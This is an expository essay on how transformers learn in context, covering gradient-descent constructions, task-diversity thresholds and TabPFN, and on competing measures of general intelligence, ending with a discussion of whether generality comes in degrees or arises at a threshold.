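In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) give the best-known account of how a network could learn from its prompt. For each task, they drew ten random weights W and ten inputs x, each a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and computed y = Wx without noise. The prompt contained ten tokens, each joining an input with its y, and a query token joining a new input with a zero in place of the missing y. They trained the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction for the missing y. Every training step used new tasks, so the network had no fixed list of tasks to recall.

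An attention layer updates each token with information from the others. It computes a key and a value from each token, and a query from the token it is updating. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the layer adds. Standard transformers use a function called softmax to turn the match scores into shares that sum to 1. The researchers left this step out, which makes the attention linear.

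Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples would minimise

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wx_i − y_i)²

where N is the number of examples. One step from W = 0 with learning rate η gives weights whose prediction for a new input is

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_new)

A linear attention layer can compute this sum directly. It uses the x part of each token as both key and query, so that the match score is x_i · x_new, and the y part as the value. A fixed factor in the layer supplies η/N. (The construction produces the result with the opposite sign, which the output step reverses.)

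In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), let η be 0.3, so η/N is 0.15. For the new input 3, the match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The layer adds 0.15 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 4.5. Gradient descent gives a slope of 0.15 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1.5, so it also predicts 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting from each y the part that the slope of 1.5 explains, which leaves 0.5 and 1. A second layer of the same kind fits these remainders, raising the slope to 1.875 and the prediction to 5.625. This is equivalent to a second step of gradient descent.

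This construction shows only that suitable weights exist, but training also found them. After a correction for scale, the weights of a trained one-layer network matched the constructed ones, and a network that used the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supports this with a proof for one layer of linear attention.

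The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. When the researchers scaled up the inputs, the loss of both rose quickly, because the learning rate suited only the range used in training. If the two examples above become (2, 4) and (4, 8), the correct slope is still 2, but a step with η = 0.3 gives a slope of 6.

Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ described them well. Before each step it transforms the inputs,

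x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

where X contains the inputs from the prompt and I is the identity matrix. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) likewise reports convergence faster than plain gradient descent allows.

The match with gradient descent weakened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. With five separate layers, averaging the weights no longer worked. A single layer with softmax couldn't match gradient descent, and using two parallel attention heads brought it closer but not all the way. When the input and its y came in separate tokens, the first of two layers seemed to copy them into one token, leaving only the second layer to do a gradient step.

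### Why this may not describe language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of in-context learning in larger models. The construction proves that some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent for regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish this from the claim that language models do so after ordinary training on text, which they give several reasons to doubt.

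Language models learn to predict the next word of natural text, while the regression networks were trained only on prompts made of example pairs from the same family of tasks as the test. Shen and colleagues argue that this training prepares the networks for such prompts, so it can't explain how in-context learning arises from training on text.

The constructed weights also differ from real ones. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's language model LLaMa, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. In the language model GPT-J, the weights kept changing during training while in-context learning stayed about as good, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on one particular setting of the weights.

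Finally, a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often change their answers when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference on LLaMa-7B, using eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders. Order sensitivity alone does not rule out gradient descent on one example at a time, because its result also depends on order. In their wider comparison, however, in-context learning and gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities differently.

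Earlier work concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis. The 2025 paper *Learning without training* still calls it "a prominent hypothesis" and notes that tests on standard transformers have largely used prompts made of input-output pairs.

### Varying the number of training tasks

The regression networks saw new tasks at every step, so those experiments couldn't show what happens when a network can recall tasks from training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a transformer only on a fixed set of M tasks. Each task was a vector w of eight random numbers, and y was w · x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. Each prompt held up to 16 examples with new inputs and noise, so only the tasks repeated.

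Linear regression has the advantage that researchers can calculate the best possible predictions under either strategy. They compared the network with two reference predictors.

**Recall.** The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, averages the M training tasks. Before dividing by the total of all the weights, it gives task i the weight

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²)

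For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared errors add up to 5 for w = 1 and to 45 for w = −1. The weights are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁹⁰, so the weighted average is almost exactly 1.

**Learning.** Ridge regression assumes that w could be any vector, with small numbers likelier than large ones:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs. This is the least-squares formula with an added term that pulls the result towards 0. In the example it gives 10 / 5.25 = 1.90, which predicts 5.71 for x = 3.

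Recall is the better strategy on the training tasks. Suppose the prompt contains one noisy example from the task w = 1, say (1, 1.5). Recall returns almost exactly 1, and ridge regression returns 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2. A network that only minimised its training loss would therefore always recall.

For small M the networks did just that, but not for large M.

| Training tasks | Behaviour of the network | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
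|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Matches recall, poor on new tasks | Closer to recall |
| From 64 to about 16,000 | Between the two | Mostly closer to recall |
| Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 | Close to ridge regression, also on new tasks | Closer to ridge regression |

The last row is surprising because the network trained on each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times, over 128 million prompts, and the extra training still moved it towards the method that works on all tasks, even though this gave a higher training loss. Raventós and colleagues found the threshold in the same place when they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. On these, the network did as badly as recall when trained on 32 tasks, and as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768.

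The network did better on new tasks than a predictor that replaces each training task with a cloud of nearby tasks, even with the best cloud size. This suggests that the network wasn't simply blurring together training tasks it couldn't store exactly.

The threshold depends on the network and the family of tasks. For a smaller transformer it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it rose with more layers or wider ones. Weight decay lowered it but hurt performance. When the researchers raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold grew only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶ tasks. The space of possible tasks grows much faster. Even with only two values per dimension, there are 256 combinations in 8 dimensions and 4.3 billion in 32.

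### From digits to other pictures

The new regression tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Kirsch and colleagues tested generalization to tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each task, they multiplied every image's pixels by one fixed random matrix and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might be labeled 7. A transformer then read a series of these scrambled images with their labels and predicted the label of the next image.

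The network's behaviour changed as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it memorised them and answered correctly from the first picture. With more, its accuracy rose over the course of the prompt, but only on training tasks, because it was identifying which one it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its accuracy also rose over the prompt on new tasks and on other sets of pictures.

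The table shows the accuracy on the 100th picture, after 99 labelled examples. The transformer had trained only on tasks made from MNIST. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updated the weights of a network after every example. A random guess is right 10% of the time.

| Test pictures | SGD | Transformer with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| Clothes | 50.8% | 62.2% |
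| Japanese characters | 37.9% | 53.4% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 10.2% | 14.6% |

The transformer learned faster than SGD on all five, but on photographs it was barely better than guessing. When a network trained on photographs first converted the pictures into more useful features, accuracy on the animals and vehicles rose to about 45%. An earlier learned algorithm with hand-built symmetries beat the transformer on every row, so building in less structure lost some accuracy.

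More tasks weren't always better. With too many, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, and some networks never left this plateau within the 50,000-step limit. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using the same label order in part of every batch removed it, apparently because the network could start by memorising something easy.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that the amount of memory available while processing the prompt predicted performance better than the number of weights. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network that must compress everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory, reached only 25% on the digits.

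### Why the shift happens and whether it lasts

Recall gives the lowest training loss, so why does a network ever learn the more general method? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A network that recalls has to store every task, whereas ridge regression needs the same short procedure however many tasks there are. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds that a network recalls after N training steps is

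γN^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here ΔL is the advantage of recall in training loss. C measures how much more complex recall is, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. They fitted α, γ and another constant inside C to the networks' behaviour.

Early in training C dominates and favours the general method. Later the term with N overtakes it. The odds are even at

N* = (C / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

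If α is 0.5, doubling C makes the general method last four times as long. More training tasks raise C and also eventually shrink ΔL, because the two strategies give nearly the same answers when the set of tasks is dense enough. With three numbers fitted to networks from 11 training runs, the formula closely predicted the outputs of other networks in regression and two other kinds of task.

On this account, the general method is often temporary, which conflicts with the claim that longer training above the threshold only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards recall even with many tasks, though mainly in a simpler problem, estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

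Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each state sets the probabilities for the next. They found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training chains:

- Below the lower threshold, the network recalls and never solves new chains.
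- Between the thresholds, it solves new chains for a while and then falls back on recall.
- Above the upper threshold, they expect it to solve new chains however long it trains.

The researchers inferred the upper threshold from the length of the temporary phase, which quadruples when the gap between the number of chains and that threshold halves. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits during training, and the upper one to the network's inability to store that many chains.

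Removing connections one at a time also revealed the circuits. After the sequence A B A C A B A, the general circuit finds the earlier places where A occurred, looks up what followed (B, C and B), and predicts B with a probability of about two thirds. The recall circuit instead summarizes the whole sequence, uses the summary to identify the chain, and retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. So in this setting, recalling and learning differ in their internal computation as well as their outputs.

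*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for a simplified model. The loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks, but falls steadily when there are 100. The training loss falls in both cases.

The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 small networks trained only on tasks whose directions lay within some angle of a fixed direction. The networks began to solve tasks in almost the opposite direction once that angle reached about 120 degrees. This threshold was about the same in three dimensions as in more. Networks trained on a few tasks spread over a wide range did badly even on new tasks within that range, so the training tasks have to be dense as well as varied.

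### TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer that applies the same idea to tables. A user gives it some complete rows and others missing one column, and it predicts the missing entries without updating its weights.

It learned to do this from artificial data. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), its training used about 130 million synthetic tables, which a program drew from structural causal models. These are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some noise, as when rainfall determines a harvest and the harvest helps to determine a price. For a table D, TabPFN approximates

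p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here π is a process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit the table better. Ridge regression does the same for straight-line relationships, so TabPFN extends the general strategy of the regression experiments to a much wider family of relationships.

People use tabular foundation models on real tables from unrelated fields. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026) applies them to the decay of atomic nuclei, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) covers their use by lenders. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), they do better than language models that read a table as text when the table has enough rows.

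TabPFN is limited by table size. The credit-risk review lists up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns for TabPFNv2, and 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns for TabPFN-2.5. These limits are soft. The software for version 3 reports an error by default above 10,000 rows or 500 columns, but a user can switch off the check, as *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) did for pictures. For wide tables, the program makes up to 32 passes with at most 200 columns each, so it skips almost half of the data in small photographs of 12,288 columns.

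The amount of computation is one reason for such limits. If every cell exchanges information with the others in its row and column, the work for n rows and m columns grows as n²m + nm², so doubling both rows and columns multiplies the work by eight.

The training data also limit the method. To build a version for tables whose underlying rules change over time, researchers changed the process that generates the synthetic training tables. They can extend the general method to new kinds of table by training it on a wider range of tables.

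### General over a family of tasks

These networks learned an algorithm that works across a family of tasks. In the experiments, the limits of that family depended on the number of training tasks, the range of directions, the scale of the inputs or the size of the table.

Within this family of tasks, a user can change the task by changing only the examples in the prompt, but the goal is always to predict with a small error. Oliver Sourbut objected to Wentworth's definition because least squares accepts endlessly many tables but only one goal. His objection applies here almost unchanged, since ridge regression is a small modification of least squares. We also can't tell from a network's outputs whether it searches. A network resembles a search process if each layer improves on the previous layer's fit, as in the construction with gradient steps, but another network could produce the same predictions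 in a different way.

TabPFN is a strong example of one method that works on unrelated problems. A physicist and a lender can use the same weights, and each supplies only a table. The networks also handle tasks they weren't trained on, as long as those tasks belong to the same family as the training tasks or, in the study of directions, are not too far outside it.

These networks produce little guidance of their own for a new problem. GD++ comes closest because its transformation depends on the inputs in the prompt, but training fixes the transformation's strength and the learning rate, so larger inputs cause trouble. Later layers work on what earlier ones left unexplained, but always in the same order, and the network doesn't choose subgoals.

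Transformers do not spend more computation on harder instances, since their number of layers is fixed. When von Oswald and colleagues applied one trained layer 50 times, the loss kept falling, but only after they reduced the size of its updates by a quarter. Without that correction, the repeated layer quickly diverged.

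## Is generality a matter of degree or a threshold?

The regression transformers partly support both answers. The range of tasks a network could handle depended on how large and varied its training was, which suggests that generality is a matter of degree. But the networks switched from recalling tasks to solving new ones once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. Several researchers have proposed a scale of generality, which would make the question easier to settle.

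### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their environments include the goal, because the environment hands out the rewards. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. Each extra bit of K(μ) halves the weight.

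Two of their examples are small enough to calculate. In both, the agent has two buttons, and the rewards halve each cycle. The first reward comes before the agent acts.

- In the alternating game, cycle k pays 2^−k if the agent's last two presses were different.
- On the slide, button 1 means resting at the bottom, which pays 2^−k / 16. Button 2 means climbing, which pays nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it presses and gets 2^−k.

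Suppose one agent remembers its last two presses and maximizes only the next reward. Once it has learned the games, it alternates in the alternating game and rests on the slide. If it did so from the start, it would earn 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.25 in the alternating game and 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 0.031 on the slide. A second agent always presses button 2, so it earns 0 in the alternating game and 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 0.167 on the slide.

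If these were the only two environments, the choice of reference machine would determine which agent is more intelligent. The second machine in the table has a short built-in command for slides.

| Reference machine | Bits for the alternating game | Bits for the slide | Score of the alternating agent | Score of the climbing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 252 millionths | 41 millionths |
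| Second | 12 | 5 | 1,038 millionths | 5,208 millionths |

Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But the constant is in the exponent, so a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In an environment they consider, one first action leads to the highest possible reward forever, and any other leads to no reward. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent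 that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine, can score close to 0 on another.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. One possible rule is that a short program must be able to translate between the machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

The scale has other problems. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the preference for simple ones. The score also ignores how much computation an agent uses, so taking a billion years per move doesn't lower an agent's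 score.

Even so, the formula gives one ranking that most people would accept. Legg and Hutter place a very basic learner, which keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Their reason is that Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

### Dividing by the cost

AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization. He measures optimization power in bits, based on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A smaller share means more bits. The 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has 3,674,160 states, so reaching the solved one takes log₂ 3,674,160 ≈ 21.8 bits. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is this power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization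 that went into the system beforehand.

The two divisors can lead to opposite conclusions. A table for a single maze with 1,024 possible exits gives the right exit, which is worth 10 bits, with almost no computation, so it scores very high per second of computing. But somebody had to search the maze to fill in the table, so it scores low when the divisor includes that earlier work. The table's score is similarly low on Chollet's measure, which divides by built-in knowledge and experience.

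It is also unclear what counts as a resource. A commenter under Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, argued that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else, which depends on the agent's goals. The owner of a machine that would otherwise be idle gives up almost nothing by using its computing time. Dividing by resources used also gives a number for each domain but no rule for combining them, so the "cross-domain" part of the definition still needs weights like those in Legg and Hutter's formula.

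### Separating generality from capability

A savant can do very hard things of one kind, while a simple assistant may do easy things of every kind. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use two numbers to keep these apart. They plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves, against h. Capability is the area under the curve:

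Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent is fully general, on their account, if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Its curve is then a single step. Spread measures how far a curve departs from that:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| What the solver solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
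| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the problems at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

If routes and parcels each make up half the problems at every level, the solver in the third row might handle every route but no parcel. It has the same capability as the solver in the second row but fails on a whole kind of problem.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied this to real results, including those from a test in which people and programs continue a series of letters. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the 48 people, because they failed on some easy series with a different pattern. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so the two can vary separately. Each test used only one kind of puzzle, though, so an infinite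 generality score on the letter test would mean only that a solver has no gaps among letter series.

The result also depends on the measure of difficulty. The researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they judged a flower's difficulty by how many of its nearest neighbours belong to another species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they judged it by how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine.

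### Solvers that nobody can rank

All these scales reduce many results to one or two numbers, which loses information because solvers can't always be ranked in a single order by the problems they solve. One solver covers another if, within the same budget, it solves every problem the other solves. If two solvers each solve a problem the other can't, neither covers the other. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered a partial order.

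The satisfiability solvers from the SATzilla study are an example. Kcnfs06 solved 81% of the random formulas and 13% of the industrial ones, and Eureka solved 40% and 84%. Some random formulas must therefore be solvable for Kcnfs06 but not for Eureka, and some industrial ones the other way round. If a share p of the formulas is random, their average results are equal when

81p + 13(1 − p) = 40p + 84(1 − p)

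which gives p = 71/112, or about 63%. Kcnfs06 is ahead if more than 63% of the formulas are random, and otherwise Eureka is ahead.

If one solver solves every problem that another does, it ranks at least as high under any set of positive weights. If each solves a problem the other doesn't, either can be ranked higher by putting nearly all the weight on a problem that only it solves. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to choose weights when they construct their reference machines.

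They also proved that covering doesn't help if the class contains every computable environment. If a rival does better than an agent in some environment, the two must act differently in some situation. Another environment can lead them to that situation, then reward the agent's choice forever and give the rival nothing. So no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, even if the other acts at random. The same holds for some smaller classes, because the environments in the proof are fairly simple.

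With a realistic problem class, one solver can often still be called more general than another, even though there is no single answer to how general each one is. A program that runs Kcnfs06 and Eureka side by side can solve every problem that either one solves, if it has twice the time. A solver that gains a skill without losing any others becomes more general under every choice of weights.

### The case for a threshold

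The history of computers offers the best precedent for a threshold. An adding machine does one job, and a machine that also multiplies does two. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads a description of any other computing machine and imitates it, so each job no longer needed a new machine.

The step to full generality can be extremely small. Suppose a machine has counters that hold whole numbers of any size, and its program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another instruction if the counter is at 0. A machine with one counter can't carry out every computation, but in the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two can, given a suitable encoding of the input.

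A solver might cross a similar threshold when it can both pose and solve its own subgoals. A route finder that accepts only junctions as goals can't use "have the key" as a subgoal for the parcel in the locked warehouse. If somebody extends its goal language so that the condition of any action can be a goal, it can pose the key as a subgoal, then whatever it needs to get the key, and so on. It accepts every subgoal it produces, so nobody has to add another kind of goal by hand for problems with the same actions.

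This closure isn't enough by itself, since the route finder already had it for routes, whose subgoals are all junctions. The solver's goal language must also cover the subgoals that a broad class of problems requires, and the solver must be able to achieve them.

Wentworth suggests that a trained AI system's abilities could similarly grow quickly and broadly if it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. For instance, suppose a system has 20 skills but uses them only in 50 fixed sequences of three. With search, it can try any of the 8,000 possible sequences of three for a new goal, without learning any new skills. If it had only three skills when it acquired search, there would be only 27 sequences, so the immediate gain from search depends on how many skills the system has already learned.

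Wentworth calls this a possibility and gives no experiment in which it happened. The example also makes search look too easy. A system can quickly try all 8,000 three-step sequences, but there are about 10²⁶ sequences of 20 steps, so it would again need good heuristics.

### The case for degrees

One commenter on Conjecture's essay *Searching for Search* objects to the idea of a threshold. The commenter expects language models to contain many snippets of specialised search, each used where it applies, and sees no reason why these must change in kind instead of just growing. Researchers would then need to find these snippets rather than wait for one general procedure.

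Another commenter expects a spectrum from systems that run on heuristics alone to general-purpose search. In this account, a system's heuristics help less as it meets harder and more varied problems, so it uses search more often and in more ways. It might eventually use search for everything, but it could also stop well short of that because search takes a lot of computation.

A third participant asked for an example of something just short of general search that a language model could have without becoming clearly more capable. He suggested a model that learns the rules of chess and looks for good moves using a few simple heuristics, but he doubted that this was "just short", since the properties it lacked seemed important. The difficulty of finding a convincing example is some evidence for a threshold. But the chess model accepts many positions and searches through them, so a solver can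 have some of the properties of general search without the others.

The stronger reason to treat generality as a matter of degree is that universality doesn't limit how long a computation takes. Minsky's two-counter machine is universal, but in the usual construction it stores several numbers as exponents of primes. The number 1,000, which takes ten binary digits in an ordinary computer, becomes 2^1,000, a number with 302 decimal digits. The machine has to count up to it one at a time, so it can't do even school arithmetic within the lifetime of the universe. Levin search is general in the same sense and can also take impractically long.

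### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, the same disagreement surfaced in public over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only think of themselves as general. People are bad at chess, he said, because they have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He had already called human intelligence "quite specialized" in a talk in Paris, quoted in *AMI not AGI?*.

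Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must be specialised to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he thinks the brain's architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

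A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

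A counting argument supports the claim that humans can solve only a tiny sliver of possible problems. A rule that answers yes or no to every 50-bit input has 2⁵⁰ answers, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list. A typical one wouldn't fit in a memory of 10¹⁵ bits. But these are patternless lists that nobody wants to compute. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of general intelligence that cover everything computable, but the theorem doesn't rule out a solver that does well on every problem people care about. Whether the problems humans can't solve count against their generality depends on which class of problems a general solver should handle, and LeCun and Hassabis have different classes in mind.

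They also make different assumptions about time. A person who knows the rules could carry out a chess program with pencil and paper. The programs of the mid-1970s examined about a million positions per move, so a person examining one position a minute without a break would need nearly two years for each move. People can therefore play chess at that level if they have no time limit, as Hassabis says, but not in a game, as LeCun says.

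The invention of chess, science and aircraft supports Hassabis better than the Turing machine does, because people achieved these things with ordinary resources. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun locates intelligence in solving new problems without prior training. That standard seems to favour people too, since Benito did most of his jobs only once. The remaining dispute is about how the range of problems people solve compares with the range other systems could reach, which is a question of degree. Goldfeder and colleagues in effect treat it as one, proposing to judge systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how many kinds they can learn.

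### Sharp steps and gradual growth

Both views can be right if thresholds belong to particular properties and degrees belong to the solved range. The delivery van's trip with several stops is a simple test. A pathfinder that accepts only a start and a destination can't take this goal at all. Adding a list of stops to its goal language is one step, and afterwards it accepts any number of them. Suppose it then tries every order at a million orders a second for one day. It can do

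8.64 × 10¹⁰ orders

which is enough for 13 stops but not for 14. With a thousand times the computing power it gets to 16. If it instead stores the best way to visit each set of stops, and has the memory for this, a million steps a second for one day are enough for 26 stops. The accepted range jumped once, while the solved range grew with the budget and the method.

The range of problems a solver can solve can also grow steeply without any abrupt change in the solver. Suppose a solver can achieve a share p of all kinds of subgoals, and each problem requires achieving n subgoals. If the subgoals are independent, the solver solves a share pⁿ of the problems.

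| Share of subgoals it can achieve | Solved with 3 subgoals | Solved with 10 subgoals | Solved with 100 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

A sudden jump in a benchmark score can come from gradual improvement in the parts. If a solver must complete ten subgoals, raising its success rate on each from 90% to 99% dramatically improves its chance of solving the whole problem, which might look like a threshold. With three subgoals, the improvement looks modest, and with 100, most of the gain comes above 99%. Real subgoals aren't independent, since a solver that can get one key can probably get another, so the actual curves may be less steep.

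Conversely, a sharp change in one part of a search process may leave the range of problems it can solve almost unchanged. Adding a second counter to a one-counter machine makes it universal, but it can still finish hardly any useful calculations in a day. A solver extended to accept any goal that a program can check will solve few additional problems until it has heuristics suited to those goals.

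Wentworth's suggestion goes further than either of these cases, because it requires a single new ability to widen the solved range in many unrelated domains at about the same time. The regression networks don't test it, since their transition involved one family of tasks and happened at different numbers of training tasks in networks of different sizes. A better test would measure a system's solved range throughout training on, say, routes, logic puzzles and timetables, with the same budget each time. If all three ranges widened together soon after a search process appeared inside the system, and removing that process undid the gains, this would be good evidence of a threshold. If they widened at different times, each with its own heuristics, the commenters who expect a spectrum would have the better case.
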